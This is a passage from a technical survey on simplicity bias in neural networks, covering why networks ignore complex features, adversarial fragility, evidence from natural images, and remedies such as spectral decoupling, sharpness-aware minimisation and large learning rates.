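The trained network is fragile because it responds to all k cluster directions at once, much as a linear classifier would. This is consistent with the majority-vote argument because the two datasets differ. In LMS-5, every example contains evidence from all 50 features. Adding them makes the total evidence 50 times as large but the sensitivity to a perturbation only √50 times as large, so the margin grows. In the clustered data, an example contains evidence only from its own cluster. Responding to the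 other k − 1 directions adds sensitivity but no evidence, so the margin shrinks. Whether using more features improves robustness therefore depends on whether those features occur together.

The result involves a kind of simplicity bias, since the network behaves like a linear classifier where a more complicated one would be safer, but the simple function it learns uses every feature. The result also offers another explanation of why perturbations transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues offer one too, arguing that different networks learn similar non-robust features. We therefore can't use transfer to decide which account is right.

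Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Averaging* that, after a finite number of gradient descent steps on similar data, each hidden unit's weights come to resemble an average of the cluster centres for one class. Labelling each example by its cluster, instead of only its class, made the units specialise and restored robustness of order √d. Networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ten labels, whose outputs the researchers then merged into two classes, were also more robust than networks trained with two labels. Finer labels don't guarantee robustness, though, because the paper also constructs a fragile network that classifies all the clusters correctly.

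Other work attributes adversarial fragility to the way networks store features. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that an attacker can cause a large change in one feature by slightly changing many others that overlap with it. In small models, they made each feature active less often, which increased the number of features per dimension, and vulnerability mostly rose with that number. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports related effects in small models and vision transformers, but concludes only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), cautions that a formula for attacking overlapping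 features doesn't by itself show that superposition is the cause.

### A small margin with only one feature

A network can have an unnecessarily small margin even when there is no second feature to ignore. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) studied a network with two hidden units and two training points, at −1 and 1 on a line. The most robust threshold is zero. Under gradient descent the threshold converges to zero, but from almost every starting point the remaining distance after t steps shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t).

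At that rate, halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps. If the threshold were 0.4 from its best position after 1,000 steps, it would take about a million steps to get within 0.2 and a trillion to get within 0.1. In their simulations, convergence was often even slower. Part of a network's fragility could therefore come from poorly placed boundaries on the features it does use, as the adversarially trained domino networks also suggest.

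### What is known about natural images

Chang and colleagues ran the closest test of Shah and colleagues' conjecture on photographs. They adjusted the simplicity bias of CLIP models, fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, and then attacked them with projected gradient descent (PGD), which improves a perturbation over repeated gradient steps. The table compares the weakest and strongest bias they tested for each model.

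| Model | Accuracy without attack, weakest → strongest bias | Accuracy under PGD, weakest → strongest bias |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.0% → 96.7% | 41.2% → 26.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 96.9% → 97.0% | 33.9% → 22.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 97.7% → 98.0% | 32.5% → 17.3% |

Models with a stronger bias were much less robust, although they were slightly more accurate on unaltered images. However, ResNet-101's robustness rose a little at first as its bias increased, and results were mixed for an attack that uses only the model's output scores. When ResNet-50 had a stronger bias, attacks made on it also transferred slightly better to ResNet-101, reducing ResNet-101's accuracy to 53.5% instead of 55.3%.

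The conjecture would predict this, but the measure of simplicity concerns coarse and fine detail, not how many features a model relies on. The changes to activation functions and layer scaling that strengthened the bias could also affect robustness in other ways. Chang and colleagues' own explanation is that resisting attacks requires a more complicated decision boundary, which could be true however many features a model uses.

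A direct test would make an image network rely on more features without changing how it detects each one, then measure whether attacks need larger perturbations. This is possible in principle with synthetic data in which each feature is a separate coordinate, but with photographs researchers would first have to identify and separate the features.

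## Does it happen on natural data?

When Shah and colleagues submitted their paper to NeurIPS in 2020, one reviewer objected that one can always construct a dataset on which a simplicity-biased algorithm fails. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning algorithm beats another when averaged over every possible task. A failure on domino images therefore doesn't show that the same bias causes failures on ordinary photographs. Later studies of natural data found that networks prefer simple features and functions, but did not find that they ignore everything else.

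### The objection and the reply

Another reviewer thought the paper used the word "explains" too freely, given that it mostly studied toy data. The area chair, who summed up the reviews, wrote that Shah and colleagues had no evidence that the bias hurts networks trained on natural images. The area chair added that "simple feature" has no clear meaning for a photograph, where a feature could be a pixel, a patch or the output of a filter.

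Shah and colleagues replied that they had modelled their datasets on failures seen on real data, such as models that follow syntactic cues instead of meaning. They also agreed to say that their results applied to the datasets they had built. The reviewer who had raised the no-free-lunch objection didn't find the argument decisive, but raised their score by one point. The reviewer who had complained about "explains" lowered their score by one point because the overclaiming remained. In the published version, Shah and colleagues only "conjecture" that the pitfalls occur more widely.

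Hermann and Lampinen's reviewers also asked whether results on coloured shapes would carry over to ImageNet. Much of the research still relies on constructed images. In 2026, Marty and colleagues tested their theory on a semi-synthetic benchmark, and Yunis used the original dominoes.

The objection affects two claims differently. The mild claim is that a network's output depends more on simple features than on equally predictive complex ones. The extreme claim is that the complex ones have no effect. To test the extreme claim on a photograph, researchers would have to identify the predictive features, then change all of them except the simple one.

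### How many directions does a classifier use?

Morwani and colleagues look for directions in the input that determine the output, which avoids having to name features. As in their domino experiment, they trained only a small network, whose input was the 2,048 numbers that a pretrained ResNet-50 produced for each photograph.

After training, they found the few directions that the small network's first layer emphasised most. They split each input x into the part along those directions, Px, and the remainder, P⊥x. They then combined parts from two different photographs:

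x̃ = Px⁽¹⁾ + P⊥x⁽²⁾.

If only the chosen directions matter, the network should respond to x̃ as it did to the first photograph. The researchers trained a new network on P⊥x alone to check that the remainder was also useful.

They ran this test on Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet; on a two-class version of Imagenette with only tench (a fish) and English springers (a dog breed); and on Waterbirds.

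| Dataset | Directions kept | Accuracy, original inputs | Accuracy, remainder replaced | Relative change in scores | Accuracy of new network on remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 29% | 91.4% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 34% | 71.9% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 25% | 89.9% |

Replacing the remainder reduced accuracy by less than four percentage points. The output matched the label of the second photograph, which supplied the remainder, at rates close to chance: 49.5%, 9.3% and 62.5%. The last rate is higher because about three quarters of the Waterbirds images show land birds, so two unrelated images often have the same label.

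But a single direction can combine many features in the everyday sense. A linear classifier with the score w·x + b depends only on the direction w, even if w combines hundreds of cues about colour, shape and background, so it would pass the mixing test perfectly. A linear classifier with ten classes needs at most ten directions, the number that Morwani and colleagues kept for ten-class Imagenette. Their trained networks were nearly linear. Along the two main directions of the weights, a linear rule reproduced about 96% of the decisions of the two-class Imagenette network and 97% of those of the Waterbirds network. The result is therefore good evidence that the networks computed simple functions, but we can learn little from it about how many visual cues those functions used.

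The accuracy of the new network is also hard to interpret, because the remainder may still contain the same cue. On the dominoes, removing one direction probably left some information about the digit behind. A network trained on the remainder reached 98.95% accuracy, while GoogLeNet trained on the photographs alone had reached only 95.4%. On Waterbirds, the first network and the new one could both be using the background.

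The scores themselves changed by 25% to 34%, so the networks don't meet Shah and colleagues' standard for invariance, which requires essentially identical scores. The change doesn't prove that the networks used a second feature, since it could come from leftover parts of the first.

The pattern was weaker in the lazy regime, in which the weights barely move. On ten-class Imagenette, replacing all but 15 directions still lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 68.3% and changed the scores by 56%. All these results concern a small network on top of a frozen ResNet-50, so they don't show which features the ResNet-50 itself had learned or missed.

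### Easy and hard groups in balanced data

A preference for what is easy can also do harm when there is no shortcut to take. Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, studied datasets made of two equally large groups, one easier to classify than the other. Group membership gave no information about the label. They first trained a separate network on each group and recorded the gap in test accuracy. They then trained one network on both groups and measured the gap again. The amplification factor is

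k = gap after joint training / gap after separate training.

If the gap is 10 points after separate training and 12 after joint training, k is 1.2, meaning joint training has put the harder group further behind than its difficulty alone would.

To build such groups, Bell and Sagun used CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs with 20 broad categories. One of their tasks combined an easy pair, flowers against aquatic mammals, with a hard pair, medium-sized mammals against carnivores. The network had to give flowers and medium-sized mammals one label, and aquatic mammals and carnivores the other. A ResNet-18 learned the easy pair sooner, but eventually classified every training image in both pairs correctly. On test images, the accuracy gap between the pairs stayed larger than when each pair was trained separately, mainly because accuracy on the hard pair was lower.

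Across 30 such tasks, k was 1.19 ± 0.12 for the ResNet-18 and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, a much smaller convolutional network. LeNet's gaps may have shrunk only because it did poorly on every task. For the ResNet-18, k peaked at around 1.2 early in training and then settled a little above 1. Widening the network lowered k almost to 1. Stronger weight decay did not change k, but a penalty on how steeply the output changes with the input pushed it below 1.

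Bell and Sagun also tested two datasets of natural images with social groups. One of them, FairFace, contains photographs of faces labelled by age and by the race that annotators perceived. They gave every group the same number of images and the same spread of ages, then trained a ResNet-18 to predict age. The model did worst on faces annotated as black, and the gap between this group and every other group but one was larger than after training on each group separately. Gaps with faces annotated as white were smaller than after separate training. Adding images of the group the model did worst on, until that group was about 1.6 times as large as the others, reduced the gaps.

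On Dollar Street, a dataset of photographs of household objects from around the world, joint training widened the gap between the poorest quarter of households and every other quarter. This result is harder to interpret because the types of object differed between income groups and the classifier used pretrained features.

Bell and Sagun's results support the idea that learning easy things makes networks somewhat worse at learning hard ones, but they don't show a network ignoring a redundant feature, as happens with the dominoes. A domino image has two features that each predict the label, so the network can ignore the harder one. To classify the photographs in Bell and Sagun's hard group, the network has to learn whatever distinguishes the classes in that group, or it will make errors in training.

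The cause is also uncertain. "Hard" here means that a network trained on the group had low test accuracy, which could be due to varied images or ambiguous labels as much as a complicated boundary. Bell and Sagun found that one simple property of the data, the distance between the average images of two classes, explained only about 6% of the variation in difficulty between pairs. The joint network also had to learn two tasks with the same number of weights, so it may have lacked capacity. This would be consistent with k falling towards 1 in wider networks.

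### Strengthening the bias in image models

Researchers can also vary the strength of the bias and see whether performance rises or falls. Chang and colleagues did this with three CLIP models. As described earlier, they measured the bias by dividing a model's sensitivity to coarse detail in an image (the lowest 25% of the frequency range) by its sensitivity to fine detail (the highest 20%). A larger ratio indicates a stronger bias.

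For the two ResNets, the researchers strengthened the bias by smoothing the activation functions. This method can't weaken it, so any benefit of a weaker bias would have gone unnoticed. For ViT-B/16, a transformer, they rescaled the weights of its normalisation layers, which could shift the bias either way. They fine-tuned the models at several settings and tested them on three kinds of task:

- CIFAR-10 together with two newer test sets that have the same classes
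- iWildCam, which asks for the species in photographs from wildlife cameras, including photographs unlike those in the training data
- CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions

The table shows the average result at the original and best settings. The iWildCam figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of a species' animals that the model finds with how often it is right when it names that species.

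| Task | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and newer test sets | 90.74 → 92.05, stronger bias | 91.79 → 92.67, stronger bias | 93.69 → 93.99, stronger bias |
| iWildCam | 34.94 → 36.61, stronger bias | 35.93 → 39.48, stronger bias | 35.27 → 36.73, weaker bias |
| Corrupted images | 79.70 → 81.25, stronger bias | 84.20 → 85.65, stronger bias | 91.35, original setting best |

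Shah and colleagues conjectured that simplicity bias makes networks fail when conditions change. In these experiments, a somewhat stronger bias usually helped when conditions changed. But at the strongest bias setting tested on corrupted images, both ResNets did worse than at the original setting. As the previous section described, networks with a weaker bias were more resistant to most adversarial attacks.

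The best setting also depended on the data and the model. The best bias was stronger for CIFAR-10 than for iWildCam, perhaps because CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 images contain little useful fine detail. ViT-B/16 needed less strengthening, perhaps because it was already the model most sensitive to coarse detail relative to fine detail. Without any fine-tuning, smoother activations raised ResNet-101's accuracy on PatchCamelyon, a set of medical images, from 56.1% to 61.5%, but didn't improve ResNet-50's accuracy on photographs of pets. Those comparisons can't show a loss, because they report the best setting for each dataset and the original setting was one of the choices.

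The results only partly conflict with the conjecture. The newer CIFAR-10 test sets do not reverse the link between a simple feature and the label, unlike images in which researchers put a 0 above a truck, so a simple feature that remains reliable is still useful. The study also measures sensitivity to coarse detail, which could come from one feature or many.

### Tasks that need complicated functions

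Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, tested more directly whether the usual bias reduces accuracy on ordinary data. They learned an activation function for each task, instead of choosing one, across more than 20 datasets. They described the function by its values at about 50 points and joined the points with straight lines, so it could be smooth, jagged or wavy. An inner loop trained a network with the current function, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve the network's performance on held-out data.

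They measured complexity by total variation. Starting from one training example, they moved in a straight line to another and added up every rise and fall in the network's output:

TV = average over pairs of ∫ |f′(x)| dx.

An output that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 has a total variation of 1. If it climbs to 1, drops back to 0 and climbs to 1 again, the total is 3.

The learned activation functions hardly improved on ReLU for classifying images from MNIST digits, clothing, house numbers and CIFAR-10. When the search started from ReLU, it ended near GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use. This supports the area chair's doubt about natural images, at least for accuracy on new images from the same source, where any harm from the bias seems small.

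The same images gave a different result when the network had to output the class number as a quantity. In the clothing dataset, a T-shirt is number 0 and a shirt is number 6, so similar pictures need very different outputs. Learned activation functions clearly improved accuracy on this task, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. But the task is artificial, because the class numbers are arbitrary.

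Sixteen real-world tabular datasets provide stronger evidence. A small change in one column of a table, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data at sharp thresholds. With learned activation functions, the networks did about as well as the trees. They did best, and sometimes beat the trees, when each column also had its own learned function. On an electricity dataset, the most accurate network was also the most complex. On a credit-card default dataset, simple functions were best, and ReLU did fairly well.

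The reviewers had asked for evidence that the bias can hurt performance on data that wasn't designed to make networks fail, and the tabular results provide some. But these results concern the simplicity of functions, not the choice between redundant features. To study that choice, Teney and colleagues returned to images made from MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the learned functions could change which part of the image the network favoured.

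Complexity may not account for all the gains either. On the house numbers, networks with different activation functions reached different accuracies at the same level of complexity, so the learned functions must have changed more than complexity. All the networks were small and fully connected. The supplement to *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* explains that such networks were chosen because they build in few assumptions about the data, and that the search takes too much compute to have been tried on large models.

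### Preference or complete reliance?

Experiments on several kinds of natural data support the mild claim. Small networks on top of pretrained features compute nearly linear functions, joint training tends to favour groups that are easier to classify, and standard networks fit some tabular datasets too smoothly. None of these experiments isolates a complex feature and shows that it has no effect.

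The closest test uses Waterbirds, a dataset where researchers can replace the background and keep the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks only on images where the bird and background matched, and the networks still used the bird to some extent. But those networks had been pretrained, and Waterbirds is partly artificial.

There is also reason to expect less extreme behaviour on most natural data, because simple cues in photographs usually fail on some images. Colour distinguishes swans from brown bears, for example, but not from polar bears. On the dominoes, mismatches in 1% of the images were enough for networks to learn the photograph well. A natural dataset with no such exceptions could still behave like the original dominoes. If it contained swans and brown bears but no polar bears, a network could classify every training image correctly by colour alone.

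## Which training choices weaken or strengthen it?

Shah and colleagues varied routine training settings, and extreme simplicity bias weakened only when they started from a network that already used the complex feature. Later researchers changed the loss, the optimiser, the training data and the treatment of early layers, and several found that networks then learned or used the complex feature better. Most of them tested on data in which the simple feature sometimes fails, which makes it easier to get networks to use the complex one. Gains have been small to moderate on dominoes whose halves always agree.

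### Settings that made no difference

Shah and colleagues ran most of these tests on LMS-7, which has one linear feature and many 7-slab features, and repeated the tests of optimisers and activation functions on MS-(5,7). They used small fully connected networks. An AUC of 0.5 after shuffling the simple feature means the network used only that feature.

| What they varied | Values | AUC after shuffling the simple feature |
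|---|---|---|
| Optimiser and activation function | SGD, Adam, RMSProp; ReLU, leaky ReLU, PReLU, tanh | 0.495 to 0.502 |
| Dropout and weight decay | Dropout of 0, 0.05 and 0.10; weight decay up to 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Size of the starting weights | 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 10 times the usual size, for two common schemes | 0.49 to 0.51 |

Some of these changes don't help, though they might have been expected to. Adam and RMSProp divide each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, which enlarges the steps of weights with small gradients. But a slab feature's early gradient is small because the gradients from different examples cancel, and larger steps don't give it a consistent direction. Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them, but if every unit carries the linear feature, the remaining units still supply it. Weight decay favours small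 weights, and the linear rule probably needs smaller ones than a slab rule does.

In theory, the size of the starting weights helps determine whether a network trains in the rich or the lazy regime. Morwani and colleagues proved that simplicity bias can occur in both, so the null result fits their theory.

The range of dropout rates tested was narrow. Practitioners often switch off up to half of the units, and results at a rate of 0.10 are weak evidence of what happens at rates that high.

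### Starting from a network that uses the slabs

For the experiment that did make a difference, Shah and colleagues first trained a network on 7-slab features alone until it classified every example correctly. They then mixed its weights with those of a randomly initialised network:

M(α) = α·M(slab) + (1 − α)·M(random).

At α = 0 the network is random, and at α = 1 it is the trained slab network. Accuracy on the slab data rose steadily with α. The researchers then put a linear feature in place of one slab coordinate that the network didn't depend on, and trained each mixture on the new data.

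After training, mixtures with α up to about 0.5 relied only on the linear feature. Networks with higher α still depended somewhat on the slabs, though much less than at the start. Even at α = 1, where the network could already classify the data, it learned to use the linear feature as well.

Shah and colleagues suggest that this last result comes from the loss that remained at the start of training. The linear feature still gets a small gradient, which points the same way on every example. Gradient starvation therefore only partly protects a complex feature that the network learns first.

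Reproducing this head start requires training data without the simple feature. For photographs, pretraining on a large and varied collection may have a similar effect, as the results for pretrained networks on Waterbirds suggested.

### Penalising large scores

Once the digit has raised every score, cross-entropy leaves almost no gradient for the photograph. The remedy in *Gradient Starvation*, called spectral decoupling, adds a penalty on the score itself:

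loss = ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ) + (λ/2)z²,

where z is the score in the correct direction. Without the penalty, the loss keeps falling as z grows. With it, the loss on an example is lowest where 1/(1 + eᶻ) = λz.

| λ | Score with the lowest loss | Cross-entropy factor on the gradient at that score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.2 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 3.4 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.16 |

The theory behind the penalty again uses a linearised network. Under ordinary weight decay, the network's response to a feature of strength s includes a factor of s², so doubling s quadruples this factor. The penalty on scores cancels the factor, and each training example's score then evolves independently of the others.

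*Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021) describes a second version, which pulls scores towards a chosen target instead of zero. On a two-class task, this means tuning a penalty strength and a target for each class, four settings in all. In one experiment the researchers tuned this version directly on the test data, so that result is probably optimistic.

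Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, explain differently why such penalties work. In their main example, both features are linear:

x = (10·s, y, noise).

Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples in which a shortcut coordinate equals the label 90% of the time, a second coordinate always equals it, and 298 others are noise. The classifier got every training example right, but less than 40% of test examples when the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

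The classifier had used the shortcut for most training examples and memorised the rest. Because the shortcut is ten times larger, a weight of 0.1 on it gives the same score as a weight of 1 on the perfect coordinate. The shortcut puts about 100 training examples on the wrong side. The classifier can correct them by multiplying each one's noise vector by its label and using the sum of the results as weights on the noise coordinates. Each of these examples has its own noise vector in the sum, so its score moves toward the correct side by an amount proportional to the number of coordinates d. The scores of the other examples change only by random amounts of order √d.

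With enough noise coordinates and a large enough shortcut, a classifier that combines the two needs smaller weights than one that uses the perfect coordinate. Puli and colleagues prove that the classifier with the largest margin relative to the size of its weights then depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect coordinate. This holds even when the classifier has fewer weights than training examples.

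They propose training towards equal scores on all examples, which they call uniform margins. The perfect coordinate gives every example the same score. The shortcut gives a positive score to 90% of examples and a negative one to the rest. When there are more examples than coordinates, the only linear classifier with equal scores throughout is the one that uses the perfect coordinate alone. Spectral decoupling encourages equal scores because very high ones become costly. Puli and colleagues add three losses with the same aim:

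- Marg-log penalises large scores more gently, through the logarithm of 1 + z².
- σ-damp shrinks large scores before they enter the cross-entropy loss, so that the loss is lowest at a fixed score.
- σ-stitch makes the loss rise again once a score passes a threshold.

They compared these losses with standard training and with Just Train Twice, which trains one network, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first misclassified. Each cell in the table gives two worst-group accuracies, the first for networks tuned on validation data with group labels and the second for networks tuned with class labels only.

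| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.8% / 57.5% | 70.8% / 69.1% | 60.1% / 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2% / 53.3% | 71.7% / 71.7% | 69.9% / 53.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4% / 70.3% | 80.5% / 78.7% | 69.9% / 67.8% |
| Marg-log | 82.8% / 74.2% | 78.2% / 77.9% | 68.4% / 66.8% |
| σ-damp | 79.4% / 70.8% | 78.6% / 74.8% | 69.6% / 65.6% |
| σ-stitch | 81.1% / 76.7% | 75.9% / 74.5% | 67.8% / 66.0% |

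On all three datasets, all four losses beat standard training and, without group labels, also beat Just Train Twice. Each figure averages only two runs. Refitting the last layer did even better on Waterbirds and CelebA, but it needs images with balanced combinations of features.

The argument for equal scores depends on the shortcut sometimes being wrong. If the shortcut in the example above always matched the label, the first coordinate would be 10y and the second y, and either could give every example the same score. Starting from zero weights and ignoring the noise, each gradient step would change the first weight ten times as much as the second, so the shortcut would contribute about 99% (100/101) of the score. A loss that depends only on the score could not change this ratio, because it would scale both gradients equally. Neural networks are less predictable than this linear classifier,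 but the calculation gives little reason to expect these losses to help with the original dominoes.

### Rebuilding features from the output

A penalty can also target what the last layer leaves out. In *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022) argue that networks store many copies of a simple feature and few of a complex one. They trained a small network on coloured digits and examined the 32 units before its output. Twenty-six followed colour closely and four followed shape, although colour predicted the label less well than shape did.

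The more copies of a feature a network stores, the more influence the last layer can give it. Suppose x₁ and x₂ separate the classes equally well, but the network stores x₁ in five units and x₂ in one. The classifier with the largest margin gives all six units the same weight, so x₁ gets five times as much influence as x₂.

The proposed penalty measures how badly a second, small network rebuilds the activations h from the output scores:

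penalty = ‖h − T(Wᵀh)‖,

where W holds the last layer's weights and T is the rebuilding network. A score based only on x₁ would allow T to rebuild all five copies of x₁, but not the variation in x₂ that is unrelated to x₁. In this example, Addepalli and colleagues prove that the best classifier under the penalty gives x₁ and x₂ equal total weight, however many copies there are.

The method starts from a normally trained network, retrains the last layer with the penalty, then freezes that layer and fine-tunes the layers below. If the last layer were not frozen, the lower layers could keep the penalty low by storing only copies of the digit, which are easy to rebuild.

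Addepalli and colleagues tested this on ten-class dominoes in which the digit's class always matched the photograph's. A separate ResNet-18 processed each half, and a shared last layer combined their outputs. To measure accuracy from the photograph alone, the researchers replaced the digit's activations with their average over all digits.

| Training | Accuracy from the photograph alone |
|---|---|
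| Standard | 51.9% |
| Last layer retrained without the penalty | 52.7% |
| Last layer retrained with the penalty | 59.1% |
| Lower layers then fine-tuned with the penalty | 68.1% |
| Trained on dominoes with random digits | 88.5% |

The full method closed a little under half of the gap between standard training and a network that had to use the photograph. It also improved the features the network learned. After the researchers refitted the last layer on dominoes with random digits, the network trained with the full method reached 77% accuracy from the photograph, compared with 65% for the standard one.

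The standard network can score 51.9%, far above the 10% expected from guessing, even if the digit decides its answers whenever both signals are present. Averaging the digit's activations removes the stronger signal, so even a slight response to the photograph can decide the answer, just as the photograph's part v determines the sign of z = 4d + v in the earlier formula when d is zero. The separate networks may also have helped, because units needed for the photograph could not be used for the digit instead. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty strengthens the photograph's influence, but not that the photograph would determine the answer, or even lower the network's confidence much, if the digit contradicted it.

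A penalty that encourages a network to reconstruct all its stored features could also make it respond to irrelevant detail. Addepalli and colleagues leave open how well the method works when many of those features are irrelevant to the task.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that most increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. Its inventors wanted to find solutions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) argue in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* that SAM also gives neglected features more chance to develop.

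Suppose the last layer multiplies an easy feature by 2 and a hard feature by 0.5. On one positive example, the easy feature is 3 and the hard feature, still poorly learned, is −0.5. The score is 5.75, so the example contributes almost no gradient. With ρ = 1, SAM's temporary step lowers the easy feature's weight to 1.01 and raises the hard feature's weight to 0.66.

| | At the original weights | After the temporary step |
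|---|---|---|
| Weight on the easy feature | 2 | 1.01 |
| Weight on the hard feature | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| Score | 5.75 | 2.71 |
| Factor on the gradient | 0.003 | 0.062 |

The example now counts about twenty times as much, although the network already classifies it correctly. The gradient to the hard feature also passes through a larger weight, while the gradient to the easy feature passes through a smaller one. In practice, ρ is much smaller, so a single step has a weaker effect.

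Springer and colleagues tested both effects on data whose classes could be separated by either a linear feature or a spiral. SGD learned the spiral badly. A simplified SAM that moved only the last layer's weights learned it well, and better as ρ increased. Adding either effect alone to SGD improved the network's representation of the spiral, and adding both matched the simplified SAM.

On real images they used probes to read both features from the trained networks. The error for the harder feature fell on all four datasets:

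| Dataset | Probe error after SGD | Probe error after SAM |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Waterbirds | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| Dominoes, plane or car | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| Dominoes, five types of clothing | 11.6% | 10.5% |

In the plane-or-car dominoes, where the digit and the photograph always agreed, SAM only slightly improved how well a probe could decode the photograph from the network. The network's output might still follow the digit, which Springer and colleagues didn't test. They also didn't train a network on digits alone for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the probe's accuracy came from general-purpose filters.

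### Large learning rates

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that networks trained with higher learning rates relied less on spurious features, up to the point where training became unstable. The result held for fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a transformer, and on datasets including ten-class dominoes, CelebA and Waterbirds. On a ResNet-18, raising the learning rate did as well as or better than changing the batch size, momentum or weight decay, or using SAM-style training. The main plots scale each measure to its own range, so they show the direction of the effect but not its size.

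Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to confident mistakes. Early in training, the network follows the simple feature and misclassifies the examples where that feature fails. Large steps make the scores grow quickly, so those mistakes become confident and account for most of the loss. If the simple feature fails on 10% of examples and the network gives every example a score of 2 in the direction that feature indicates, the failures supply about 45% of the total size of the gradient. At a score of 6, they supply 98%. The resulting updates can break up the part of the network that follows the simple feature. With small steps, the network can keep that part and memorise the exceptions.

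As evidence, they report that accuracy on test data without the spurious link was higher in training runs where the failures' peak share of a batch's loss was larger. This is a correlation, and a large learning rate also changes many other things, including how compressible the network is.

Puli and colleagues give nearly the opposite explanation. On CelebA, changing the learning rate and weight decay shifted the worst-group accuracy of standard training by more than 20 percentage points. The best network was trained with large values of both and stopped after 13 epochs, when the loss was about 0.4 in both groups, which corresponds to a typical score of only about 0.7. They think unstable training kept the scores low and similar, much as the loss functions they propose do. The two explanations may apply to different conditions, since Barsbey and colleagues mostly trained without weight decay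 until the network fitted every training example.

A large learning rate doesn't always help. When Shah and colleagues trained networks on the noisy linear feature, they searched learning rates from 0.001 to 0.3, and the best networks still ignored the slabs. The account based on confident mistakes may explain this. All the examples that the linear feature gets wrong lie close to its threshold, so a network that follows this feature is unsure about them rather than confidently wrong.

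The mechanism also needs examples on which the features predict different labels. In the dominoes that Barsbey and colleagues used, the digit and the photograph predicted different labels in 10% of training images. Without such images, there would be no confident mistakes to correct.

### Repeating examples and suppressing easy features

Changing how often each example appears in training has a similar limit. *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization* (2024) describes a method that trains a network briefly, then groups the examples by the network's output to find a cluster whose features are learned early. The method increases the share of all the other examples and trains on the new mixture. It improved accuracy on ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and several other datasets, with both SGD and SAM.

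LaBonte and Muthukumar's formula, from the section on unlearned features, gives a rough estimate of the effect of repeating examples. If the simple feature fails on 1% of examples, including each of those twice raises their share to about 2% and the complex feature's growth rate from 0.091 to 0.15. If the simple feature never fails, the late-learned examples in a domino dataset are probably those with badly written digits. Repeating them may help the network recognize digits, but it gives no new reason to use the photograph.

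*Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023) presents a method that finds predictive features in a network's early layers and suppresses them, so that the later layers have to learn other features. The method is based on the assumption that simple features become available in the early layers and then spread through the later ones.

This method could in principle work even when the features always agree, because it suppresses the simple feature directly and doesn't need examples where that feature fails. But it is hard to decide how much to suppress it, since a simple feature is sometimes the best one. The method uses the network's error on held-out data as a guide. On the original dominoes, a network that uses only the digit already has almost no error on held-out images of the same kind, so the error doesn't indicate that the digit should be suppressed.

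### How the remedies compare on dominoes

The published results use different measures and different levels of agreement, so they don't give a ranking.

| Change | Data | Agreement in training | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding penalty | Ten-class dominoes | 100% | Accuracy with the digit's activations averaged | 51.9% → 68.1% |
| SAM | Two-class dominoes | 100% | Probe accuracy on the photograph | 87.3% → 89.8% |
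| Large learning rate | Ten-class dominoes | 90% | Accuracy with digits and photographs unlinked | Higher |
| Spectral decoupling | Waterbirds | 95% | Worst-group accuracy | 70.8% → 80.5% |

Only the first two methods were tested on features that always agree, and neither was tested by shuffling the digits, which in 2020 revealed that networks relied on them completely. Shuffling the digits would show whether these methods change what the network relies on or mainly what it stores.

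Tuning is also harder when the two halves agree 100% of the time. Springer and colleagues chose ρ for the dominoes using validation images whose halves matched as perfectly as in the training images. SGD already misclassified only 0.1% of these validation images, so they can hardly show whether a value of ρ helps the network learn the photograph. Images with mismatched halves would show this, but anyone who has them could also add some to the training set, where even a few help a standard network learn the photograph.

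## Can several networks be made to learn different features?

Several networks can learn different features, including ones that a single network would ignore, if the training loss penalises similarity between them. Without this penalty, copies of a network trained from different starting weights all learn the same simple feature. The networks trained with the penalty all fit the training data, so someone needs outside information to choose among them.

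### Why plain ensembles fail

An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks, usually by averaging their scores. This helps when the networks make different mistakes, because correct predictions from some can outweigh errors from others. In a plain ensemble, the networks differ mainly in their random starting weights.

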